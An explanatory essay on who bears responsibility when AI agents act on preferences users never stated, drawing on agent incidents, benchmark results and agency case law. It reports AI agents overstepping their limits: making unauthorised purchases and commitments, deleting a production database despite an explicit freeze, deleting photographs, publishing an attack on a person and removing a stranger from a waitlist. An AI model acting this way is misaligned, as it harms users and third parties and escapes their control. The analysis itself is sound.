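# Who bears responsibility when an AI assistant acts on a preference the user never stated

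## What is an unstated preference, and who could be responsible for acting on it?

An AI assistant, or AI agent, is a software system that takes actions for a user, such as buying things, booking travel, writing to people or changing files. Most current assistants run on a large language model, which can read an instruction in ordinary language and plan the steps to carry it out. Users tend to give short instructions, and the assistant has to fill in the rest. An unstated preference is something the user wants, or would refuse, but doesn't mention in those instructions. When an assistant spends money or deletes files against such a preference, the loss could fall on the user, the companies behind the assistant or the other party to the deal.

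Sebastian Heyneman's trip to Davos is a well-documented example. Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum, the annual gathering of politicians and executives there. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The New York Times reported the story on 19 March 2026, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses it as a test case for liability law. Heyneman had authorised the agent to look for a way in, but not to agree to a five-figure payment. Yao's account does not mention him setting a budget or forbidding the agent to sign contracts.

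### Overlooked preferences, imputed preferences and disobedience

Heyneman's unwillingness to spend that sum was an overlooked preference, meaning an unstated preference that the assistant's action goes against. An assistant can overlook a preference without guessing what it is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and lost a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. An assistant can make that kind of mistake without considering how the user feels about the photographs.

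An imputed preference is one the user never expressed but the assistant guesses they have and acts on. Early in 2026, a 21-year-old student in California named Luo set up OpenClaw, an assistant that runs in the background and sends messages on its user's behalf. According to the Taipei Times (2026), he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent made him a profile on a dating site called MoltMatch and began screening candidates. Luo was looking for love, according to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), so the agent had guessed his wish correctly, but he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

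An assistant that wrongly guesses a preference usually also overlooks one the user has. The Davos agent assumed its user would pay for a sponsorship to get access, and in doing so disregarded another of his preferences. When an assistant guesses correctly, it overlooks nothing and the user usually doesn't comment, as when it books an aisle seat for someone who always picks one.

Assistants infer some preferences from their own records of the user. Researchers call applying remembered preferences where they do not belong *over-personalization*, and *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has models decide whether to apply or suppress each preference revealed in earlier chats when handling the present request. The records may also be wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an experiment on agents' memory systems in which an assistant had proposed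 a standing arrangement to the user. In Mem0, 83% of the retained memories recorded the arrangement as a general preference when the user had explicitly accepted it, and 10% did so when the user had never taken it up. In LangMem, 77% did so even when the user had never taken it up. An assistant using such a system could act on a "preference" that it had suggested itself, and it would be hard to fault the user for leaving that out of the instructions.

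Disobeying a stated instruction is a different failure from misjudging an unstated preference. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database, the live data his business ran on, even though he had explicitly ordered a freeze on all changes. Nobody could tell him he should have been clearer, a response that users who leave a preference unstated have to expect.

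A purchase of eggs in February 2025 comes close to the line between the two. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a user's behalf, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. In under ten minutes, it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that Fowler had asked for a price comparison and had not consented to a purchase. He had not forbidden one either, so the agent broke no instruction. It did break OpenAI's own rule. In a launch announcement quoted by the technology site Futurism, OpenAI had promised that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and said it would improve its safeguards.

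Wang and colleagues classify the egg incident as a "boundary violation", in which the agent reaches further or does more than the user asked, and the Replit deletion as a case of insufficient control. Boundary violations are the most common of their 12 failure types, with 261 of the 695 incidents. The figures count publicly reported incidents, so they don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

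### Why instructions are always incomplete

A more careful user would have avoided some of these losses, but not all of them. Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that listing every acceptable act or every limit is impractical, if not impossible, in any sufficiently complex setting. Employers have the same problem. Someone who asks an employee to send a document by overnight mail usually doesn't say which carrier to use.

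Much of what people leave unsaid is so obvious to them that they don't think to mention it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space. The user expects the assistant to keep active projects and any file that has no backup. Another user asks the assistant to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor, and assumes it will first remove the internal remarks about pricing strategy. A human colleague would probably know this without being told.

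Other gaps have less to do with shared understanding. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AM-Bench* that users may lack the time or subject knowledge to spell a task out. Sometimes the preference does not exist yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) makes this point about shopping, where much research assumes a customer who already knows what matters in a product, while real customers often have to work it out as they go. Heyneman probably had no opinion about sponsorship packages before one turned up, but he would still have refused it, so the definition of an unstated preference has to include what the user would refuse as well as what the user has in mind.

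Responsibility depends partly on how many people share the preference. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts check each of their test scenarios, partly to remove expectations that only the scenario's author held. An assistant that deletes the only copy of a file has missed something any careful person would have known. The argument that the user should have said something is much stronger when the assistant books a hotel from a chain that only the user knew they disliked. The Davos sponsorship is closer to the deleted file. A company with a marketing budget might have welcomed the offer, but few individuals would want to owe $31,000 without hearing about it first.

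### Goal, context and constraints

An underspecified instruction leaves open the goal, the facts needed to reach it, or the limits on how the assistant may reach it. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for agents, on this division. They write the user's intended task as a triple, σ* = (g*, c*, k*), for goal, context and constraints, and then blur or remove one part at a time. The result is either an ambiguous item, whose wording allows more than one reasonable reading, or a missing item, which the instruction leaves out. The examples below come from their tasks.

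| Part of the task | What a full instruction supplies | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The final result and what counts as finished | A request for a suitable summary of a file, when the user wants a line count | The name of the file, with no word on what to produce |
| Context | The people, sources, inputs and working details | A mention of available sources for a sales report, when only one is authoritative | No guidance on sources or on how to submit the report |
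| Constraints | Permitted actions, approval rules and things to leave alone | A ban on clearly secret material, beside a description of private-profile tools as resources for the task | No ban in the request at all |

An agent can notice an ambiguous phrase and ask about it, but nothing in the instructions signals a missing constraint, and the agent can finish the task without it. In the AM-Bench trials, missing constraints led agents to break rules far more often than they prevented agents from finishing. Conflicting instructions are a separate problem. Andrew Lee, the founder of the agent company Tasklet, told CBS News that they can cause trouble when they appear in a prompt, and he advised against using agents for shopping yet.

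In Heyneman's case, the goal was broad but understandable. The agent seems to have lacked context about what he could afford. It also seems to have lacked two constraints, a spending limit and a rule that he had to approve any commitment. Either constraint would have prevented the loss, even without any information about his finances.

Huang and colleagues score each run on completion (whether the agent finished the task) and compliance (whether it kept to the constraints), and a run succeeds only if it passes both. They test compliance against all the constraints of the intended task, including ones that nobody disclosed to the agent. This is a reasonable way to measure how much damage missing information does, but it would be a harsh way to assign fault, because no assistant might have been able to infer some of the undisclosed constraints.

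### The parties and the legal terms

The user gives the instruction. The developer builds the assistant or the model inside it, and the deployer offers it to users. One company often does both. "Provider" means either the developer or the deployer. A third party is anyone else the assistant deals with, such as the Swiss businessman or the shop that sold the eggs.

These roles can overlap. OpenClaw users, for example, run the software themselves and so do part of a deployer's job. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the provider's side into the language model, the program that coordinates its work, and the outside tools that carry out the actions. The model only recommends actions, and the coordinating program then runs the tools. If different firms supply these parts, each firm can blame another.

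In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal duties, including loyalty. Authority is the agent's power to act for the principal, and it covers express instructions and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An AI agent is not a legal agent merely because it is called an agent. Riedl and Desai stress that a human agent consents to the role and faces penalties for misbehaving in it, while software does neither.

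### Causing a loss, deserving blame and having to pay

"Who was responsible?" can be a question about cause, blame or liability. Someone causes a loss by contributing to it. Blame depends on whether they fell short of what others could fairly expect, given what they knew and controlled. Liability is a legal duty to pay, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. For example, an insurer may owe money for a loss that it neither caused nor could have prevented. Yao similarly separates the question of who pays, which insurance can settle, from the question of who is responsible and why.

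The three differ in the Davos case. Heyneman gave a broad instruction and went to sleep, a company supplied software that could negotiate unsupervised, the agent accepted the terms, and the businessman was willing to negotiate with it. All of these helped cause the commitment, but contributing to it is not enough to deserve blame. Heyneman could have set a budget, though someone asking for meetings may not expect to need one. The company had better reason than he did to foresee that an agent free to negotiate would eventually accept a price. The agent was the most direct cause, but it is doubtful that software can deserve blame.

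The agent cannot pay either. California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence, but it does not settle which person or company should pay. Yao would place the loss first on the firms that built or ran the agent if it lacked spending caps and confirmation steps, and would shift some of it to a user who had knowingly given the agent blanket authority. Heyneman paid the 4,000 euros, but he did so after a threat of exclusion and got to attend the event in return, so his payment is weak evidence of who owed what.

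### Three separate disputes

The businessman could have demanded the 24,000 francs from Heyneman. A third party's claim against a user like this depends on whether the agent's acceptance binds the user. Heyneman's private wishes matter less here than what the businessman could reasonably conclude from Heyneman's own words and conduct. If there is no binding deal, the businessman loses the sponsorship he thought he had sold and anything he spent in reliance on it.

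If the deal does bind the user, the user may try to recover the money from the provider. The two would then argue over the assistant's design, the user's own carelessness and their contract, which rarely favors the user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes Anthropic's terms, under which use of the service is "solely at your own risk", and finds that Replit disclaims responsibility for losses caused by errors. In the egg purchase, the shop had its money and Fowler had his eggs, so any dispute could only be between him and OpenAI.

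An injured person who had no agreement with anyone involved might have a claim against the user, the provider or both. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical delivery service in which AI systems arrange everything among themselves and a drone drops a package on a bystander. The harm in real cases has been less physical. In February 2026, an agent wrote and published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer after its code was rejected. Its operator had given it broad freedom to blog and had not read the post. The maintainer could fault the operator for that, and the provider for allowing publication without review.

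Wang and colleagues report a smaller incident that affected someone with no connection to the agent, its user or the request. An agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist to test what it could do, and then could not restore the member's place. The member lost the place regardless of what the user had left unsaid or whether the user would have approved.

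## How often do assistants guess instead of asking?

In most controlled tests published in 2026, agents that lacked a piece of information usually went ahead without asking, and they asked least when the missing information was a restriction. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they had any sign that something was missing, and the tests differ a good deal on that point.

### The same task with parts removed

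The AM-Bench benchmark, the source of the division into goal, context and constraints, has 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, compiling a sales report and setting permissions on a shared folder. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Huang and colleagues tested five language models in each of four harnesses, the coordinating programs that give a model its information and run its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

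A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task (completion) and follows every restriction in the complete version (compliance). The last column below shows the share of runs in which the agent asked for information or permission at least once.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
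| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the instructions omitted the goal, agents asked in nearly a third of runs and mostly failed to finish. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, agents asked in about one run in twenty. They finished slightly more often than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. A user looking only at the finished work could easily have missed this.

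The harness greatly affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six versions with gaps, the rate was 26.6% in NullClaw, 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw.

An agent that didn't ask may have stopped rather than guessed. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the model GLM-5.3 in Codex. When the goal was missing, 112 of 141 runs ended with the task unfinished and no rule broken, and the agent had asked a question in only 55 of those 112.

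Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked a sensible question and waited scored as incomplete. To estimate the effect, Huang and colleagues gave each run with a question the average score that the same model and harness earned on the complete version of the task. This assumes that a reply would have supplied everything missing. Success with a missing goal would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, so a good part of the apparent failure there came from agents reasonably waiting for an answer. With missing constraints, success would reach only 3.2%, because so few agents asked.

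### Which violations could a careful agent have foreseen?

The zero for missing constraints is less damning than it looks, because the evaluator checked restrictions that nobody had told the agent about. In the meeting task, the agent has to find three slots for a customer review and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing.

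The evaluator counted opening the validation packet as breaking a rule. A human assistant given the same request would probably have opened it too, and would have been surprised to learn this was forbidden. The guidelines for writing the other tasks allowed similar encouragement. The 4.7% compliance rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore limits they should have guessed.

The ambiguous version gives better evidence of carelessness. Its meeting request bans "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions still present the profile and the packet as part of the submission process. An agent therefore has reason to ask whether the ban covers these files.

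Another task, a report on website access logs, shows that agents could avoid this kind of violation. When the constraints were ambiguous, DeepSeek's larger model broke the access rules in all three of its Codex runs, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in all six of its runs, three in Codex and three in NanoBot. The DeepSeek model's reports were byte-for-byte identical in every run with complete or ambiguous instructions, so opening the extra material did not change the result.

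Storage buckets, which hold files in the cloud, are a harder case. When the constraints were missing, agents created the bucket but broke a rule in 49 of 60 runs. In the runs that Huang and colleagues describe, the agent read an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which normally give full control over an account. Most people who work with such systems would expect to need permission to read these. But the benchmark's guidelines called for restricted tools to have plausible, task-related names and less detailed descriptions, so the agent may not have known what it was opening.

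A fair test is whether the agent had access to any information that suggested the restriction. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe a user who asks a phone assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. The time and place give the assistant a reason to let emergency contacts through, even though the user hasn't mentioned them. The meeting request contained no such clue, and its wording suggested there was no restriction.

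### Wrong targets and excessive scope

When a user asks an agent to delete "the old one" and there are several old ones, the agent can tell that the request is ambiguous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of instruction with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It covers routine work on software systems, such as deleting an unused branch of code or rolling back a release. Each of its 69 task families is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

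They wrote each task in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the target, and how far a mistake could spread. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour came from the wording. The agents ran without a confirmation step.

After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state. It recorded a wrong target if the agent acted on anything other than the intended object. It recorded an out-of-scope action if the agent did more than the task needed, for example by using an overly broad command on the right object. A run could receive both labels. The figures below are shares of all runs.

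| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Out of scope | Either violation | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
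| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

Ji and colleagues also report a higher range of violation rates, 55.8% to 67.8%, counting only the runs in which the agent acted. These rates show how often acting led to a violation, but someone deciding whether to hand over a vague task needs the rate across all runs. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and also the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. A ranking that counted only finished tasks would favor it.

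Vague targets led to the most errors. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the instruction named a unique object to 75.1% when the reference was vaguest. Agents acted only slightly less often as references became vaguer, with the share of runs falling from about 71% to about 60%. The agents could see several candidates and could have asked which one the user meant, so these errors are much easier to call careless than those in the meeting task.

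The possible harm also made little difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have been irreversible and reached shared or live systems. A careful employee would slow down in the second case. The comparison is coarse, with only two levels, but the difference was small in all five pairings.

The tests do not predict how often accidents happen at work, where people often approve commands and know more about the system. Two of the three models were also small. Still, the failure does occur outside the laboratory. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent working on a test copy of the system reportedly deleted the live database that car-rental businesses relied on, along with its backups.

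### Shopping, travel and other consumer tasks

Unlike these coding agents, consumer assistants can often look up what the user did before. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a fictional owner with a history of 3,051 events. If the user asks to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the number of people.

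The agents could ask a simulated user questions. The 130 tasks had an average of 0.89 details each that only the user knew. The seven agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task and obtained between 10.6% and 44.2% of those details. Claude Opus 5, which did best, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of tasks. The models were stronger than those Ji and colleagues used, and the user answered questions, so neither small models nor silent users can fully explain why the agents asked so few.

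The failure rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, where users sometimes want the app's default setting. Ning and colleagues chose hidden answers that differed from the default where possible, to prevent agents from succeeding by luck.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 tasks that require consulting the user, set in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon, Venmo and Spotify. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8% of the tasks. It succeeded in 78.1% when the researchers put the missing facts in its prompt, and in 12.8% when the simulated user refused to reveal anything and it had to guess. On the tasks they failed, agents had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions.

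Unauthorised purchases are closer to the Davos case. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had 15 people play a customer with a given profile and decide, for each offer of clothing or a hotel room, whether the assistant should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. Sixteen models then handled the same offers. When a person had not authorised an automatic purchase, the models still bought in 39% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. The models chose to confirm 4% of the time, compared with 50% for the people.

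The participants behind these numbers often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A purchase that one person would refuse could be fine with another. The prompt also pushed the models towards buying. It told them that the user did not want messages unless necessary, and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the job unfinished. However, companies selling convenience may well write similar prompts.

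The models respected limits the user had stated. When the price was 20% above the user's stated maximum, they bought in only 0.4% of cases. But they bought 89% of the time when the information available to them described the item as a poor match for the user's taste. A budget in Heyneman's instructions might therefore have stopped his agent, but hints about his taste might not have.

When an assistant guesses, the result depends on which model the provider chose. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same hotel-booking tasks, built from 179 real properties in New York City. The models' average booking prices ranged from $247 to $393 a night. Users who don't mention price may get a hotel that reflects the model's default tendencies, and most can't know what those are.

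### Why assistants guess

Some guessing is reasonable, and people do it too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), a comparison of humans and language models, found that people seldom ask when wording is ambiguous, and that the ambiguity often seems deliberate, to keep the conversation efficient. When they do ask, they tend to act first and check afterward. That works when the act is easy to undo, but not when it is permanent, such as deleting family photographs.

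Models sometimes guess because they miss that there is a choice to make. Ning and colleagues describe an agent that booked a round trip without treating the travel dates as the user's choice, and accepted the dates the app had already filled in. But models also often detect that information is missing and carry on anyway. In the same study, one Qwen model often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then guessed. Shimizu and colleagues found that in 60% of purchases based on weak product information, the model had recorded the information as missing or conflicting. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary question answering, where models can recognise ambiguity but 80% to 95% of their responses contain only an answer.

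Ji and colleagues partly blame training. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, it learns to act rather than ask, because asking a question doesn't finish a task. This is plausible and fits the large differences between models in the same harness: in OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. But Ji and colleagues did not test the idea by training models with different rewards. Training can change the habit. For example, in *CLEAT* (2026), a model trained to ask did so on 85.6% of vague instructions, but this does not establish why other models tend not to ask.

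The evidence about harnesses is more direct, because researchers have run the same model in several of them. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek's larger model asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. The harness clearly matters, but nobody has shown which feature is responsible. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. Such a tool is not enough by itself, since every agent in iPrefBench had one and rarely used it. NullClaw is also unusual, as average rates in the other three AM-Bench harnesses differ by only about two percentage points, less than the differences between models. Codex's rate in AM-Bench may be low partly because Huang and colleagues ran it in a non-interactive mode with approvals switched off.

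The best-supported cause of guessing is the instructions the assistant receives about asking. Ning and colleagues added a step that required the agent to look for missing information and question the user before starting. The share of details known only to the user that Claude Sonnet 5 drew out rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, though more of its questions were unnecessary. A provider could add a similar step without waiting for a better model.

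How often an assistant guesses also depends on the user's wording. Shimizu and colleagues varied only the customer's standing instruction in the prompt, from buying only when certain to just buying the best match. When product information about clothing was weak, the models held back from every purchase under the most cautious instruction, but from only 60% under the most permissive. A user who gives a permissive instruction therefore bears some responsibility for the result. Even under that instruction, however, GPT-5 and the Gemini models almost always held back, while several smaller models nearly always bought, so the user's instruction does not fully excuse a provider that chose one of those smaller models.

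## Who bears the loss when a human agent misreads an instruction?

When a human agent misreads an instruction, the principal usually bears the loss if the misreading was reasonable; otherwise the agent does. Judges developed this rule long before AI assistants existed, in disputes over sugar, tallow and mortgage loans. It is uncertain whether the rule applies to software, but it addresses in detail how much a person has to spell out for someone else.

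The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is the standard summary of American agency law. Courts often follow it, though it is not legislation. Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations", that the principal wants it done. A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that expresses a wish. A wish the principal kept private doesn't limit the agent's authority unless the agent knew of it or should have worked it out.

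### What an agent may do without being told

Section 2.02 deals with how far this authority extends. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the full wording, with examples. An agent may do what the principal's instructions designate or imply, as well as things "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A driver taking a package across the country for someone may buy fuel on that person's account. An auctioneer who agrees to sell a man's hand-painted figurines may accept bids on his behalf, even if the owner never mentioned them.

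Some acts look like part of the task but fall outside the agent's authority. Suppose an agent is buying first-edition gaming books for someone, and the seller, who turns out to be the buyer's enemy from school, adds a clause to the contract that sends the buyer's old bullying claims to arbitration. The agent may sign an ordinary purchase agreement but not this one, because nobody would take a request for books as permission to give up a trial over something unrelated. The casebook bases a variant of this example on *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), where the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form had no authority to do so.

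In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, the court held homeowners to the manufacturer's terms on the packaging of shingles their roofers had ordered, opened and installed. Opening the packages was part of the job the homeowners had hired the roofers to do. The American Law Institute describes the case in *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018).

What counts as implied or incidental depends on how the agent reads the instruction, so § 2.02 also sets a test for that reading. An agent who knows what the principal means must go by that meaning. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, in light of the context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty. The agent's view of the principal's aims must fit what the principal said and what a reasonable person would infer from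 the circumstances.

If a human assistant had handled Sebastian Heyneman's request for a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, the task would plainly have included writing to people connected with the event and filling in a registration form. It probably would not have included agreeing to pay 24,000 francs, because a reasonable assistant would doubt that an individual who asked for meetings wanted to buy a corporate sponsorship.

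Under § 8.09, an agent must act only within actual authority and must obey the principal's lawful instructions. Actual authority rests on the agent's reasonable belief, so an agent who reasonably misreads an instruction still acts within that authority and breaches no duty. If the misreading is unreasonable, the agent is in breach even if the mistake was honest. *Agency Reasoning* (Reynolds and Tan, 2018) gives a slightly different account of the common law, in which an agent normally owes only due care and is strictly liable only for knowingly exceeding authority. The two accounts rarely lead to different results here, because an unreasonable misreading is usually also careless.

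The duty of care also applies to authorized work. An agent sent to buy a horse has authority to buy one, so the principal has to pay the seller. If the horse is obviously lame and the agent never looked at its legs, the agent may owe the principal for the loss. The standard is the care, competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show, according to Varsity Tutors' summary for bar-exam candidates. An agent with special skills has to use them, according to the older Restatement provision quoted in Lumen Learning's textbook. Rhee (2025), in *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms*, observes that the duty of care is broader in agency law than in the law of partnerships and other unincorporated firms.

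### Cobras for an owner who dislikes snakes

An agent's job is to carry out the principal's wishes, not to decide what would be best for the principal. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) calls the agent an extension of the principal, unlike fiduciaries who substitute their own judgment for that of the person they serve. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter.

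To test how far a broad instruction reaches, DeMott gives the example of a menagerie (a private collection of animals) whose owner gives an agent $100,000 to spend on animals "as you see fit". The owner dislikes snakes, but the agent buys cobras. Taken literally, the instruction allows any animal.

If the agent knew about the dislike, the agent should cover whatever the owner cannot recover by reselling the cobras. On DeMott's account, an agent has to interpret instructions faithfully, as the agent reasonably understands the principal would wish. "As you see fit" lets the agent choose among animals the owner might want, but it doesn't replace the owner's taste with the agent's, so buying the cobras was outside the agent's authority.

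If the agent did not know, the answer has to come from the wording of § 2.02. Suppose most menagerie owners refuse venomous snakes because insurance and trained keepers are expensive. A reasonable buyer of animals would know this and would buy cobras only if the owner asked for them. The agent again bears the loss, even though the owner never mentioned snakes and the agent meant well, because an owner should not have to list everything the whole trade already avoids.

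Now suppose that menageries commonly keep cobras and this owner's dislike is unusual. If nothing the owner said or did revealed it, the agent made a reasonable choice under a broad instruction, and the owner bears the loss. Only the owner could have prevented it, by mentioning snakes. But if the owner had a large reptile house with every common reptile except snakes, a careful agent would have noticed, and the loss could fall on the agent instead.

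The same distinction applies to the two earlier examples. A human assistant would probably be responsible for the loss of the family photographs, while the traveller would bear the cost of the disliked hotel.

The principal's wishes may also change after the instruction. Suppose the menagerie's owner says "Buy no more horses" because the stables are full, and then sells half the horses. DeMott holds that an agent should follow the principal's present wishes, as the agent reasonably understands them when acting. That might seem to let the agent buy horses again.

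The Restatement gives that argument little support. Under § 3.09, an agent's authority ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer assent. For example, an agent with a standing order to buy a horse every month would have to stop if the menagerie closed. But § 3.09 does not restore authority when the reason for a ban is gone, and § 8.09 requires the agent to obey the ban. An agent told not to buy horses therefore probably has to wait until the owner lifts the ban, even if the owner would likely be pleased to have one.

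In *Courcier v. Ritter* (1825), the Circuit Court for eastern Pennsylvania took a similarly strict view of positive orders. The court accepted that a principal may give an agent discretion because unexpected events can upset the principal's calculations. But it reasoned that if an agent could depart from an order that left no discretion, limited powers would be no different from unlimited ones, and neither side would know when an order was binding.

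### When the order has two meanings

The instruction left out the owner's dislike of snakes, whereas many of the older cases concern instructions whose words could mean two things. Livingston, a merchant in Liverpool, ordered 500 tons of sugar from a firm in Mauritius that bought on commission. He set a price limit to cover cost, freight and insurance, and added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm get a suitable ship. The firm shipped about 400 tons, and Livingston refused the sugar. He had meant one shipment of roughly 450 to 550 tons, but the firm thought it should buy what it could at his price, up to about 500 tons.

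An appeal court sided with Livingston, but the House of Lords decided for the firm in *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent honestly acts on one, the principal cannot disown the act because he meant the other. Livingston should have written more clearly. His reading would also have been hard on the firm. If the price had risen past his limit after the firm had bought 400 tons, it would have had to keep sugar bought only for him.

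The order does have to be open to both readings. In an 1851 English case, an agent was told to sell goods at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash. He sold them at 15 shillings and sixpence with two months' credit. The court accepted this because the instruction could fairly mean a price that would come to 15 shillings after allowing for interest. By contrast, in 1830 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, held that an agent who had undertaken to sell stock when the price was "at 85 or over" had to sell at 85 and could not wait for a higher price.

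The High Court of Australia, in *International Paper Company v. Spicer* (1906), applied the rule from *Ireland v Livingston* to a claim by a customer. A New York paper manufacturer had appointed agents in Sydney under an agreement that required them to submit all contracts for its approval. The customer sued when the manufacturer failed to deliver on a contract the agents had made. Chief Justice Griffith thought the clause could mean either that the agents could only pass on offers or that they could make provisional contracts, which stood unless the manufacturer rejected them. He thought an outsider had an even stronger case than an agent for a generous reading. His ruling sent the case to a new trial and did not finally decide whether the manufacturer had to pay.

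*Smith v. Union Savings*, a Colorado case, is especially useful because the agent had told the principal how he read his instructions. B. T. Smith managed a company that found borrowers for a savings and loan association in Wyoming. In 1931, Mrs Ball applied through the company for a $3,000 loan secured on her property. Her application listed $525.61 in unpaid taxes, $345.84 owed for paving and $90.86 owed for a storm sewer. The owner could pay the last two debts in instalments.

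The association sent Smith a cheque for $551.60, writing that it "should pay in full the City improvement taxes" and also cover $114.90 in delinquent taxes. Smith spent $421.72 redeeming the property from an earlier tax sale, because Colorado law also required him to pay the taxes for later years. He then paid one instalment on the paving and one on the sewer. The borrowers defaulted and were insolvent. The association sued Smith and his company for $427.62, arguing that he should have paid the improvement taxes in full. The trial judge directed the jury to find for the association.

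The Supreme Court of Colorado, in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935), reversed that judgment and ruled for Smith. It held that if an instruction has two reasonable readings, the principal, not the agent, must bear the loss from the agent's choice. The court found this instruction ambiguous because, on the balances in the application, redeeming the property and clearing both improvement debts would have cost more than $850, far more than the cheque. It found Smith's reading reasonable because requiring payment of instalments before they fell due would have been unusual in Colorado.

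Smith had also written to the association that he would pay the 1930 taxes and "all special assessments that fall due during the year 1931". He had earlier told its Denver agent much the same thing, and nobody corrected him. The association's best argument was that the words "pay in full" came in its final letter, months after his. If the cheque had been large enough, a court might well have treated that letter as a correction.

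The rule in *Smith* does not require agents to tell the principal in advance how they read an instruction, but Smith's letters clearly helped him because they gave his principal a chance to object. An agent who says nothing has to persuade a judge, after the loss, that the guess was reasonable.

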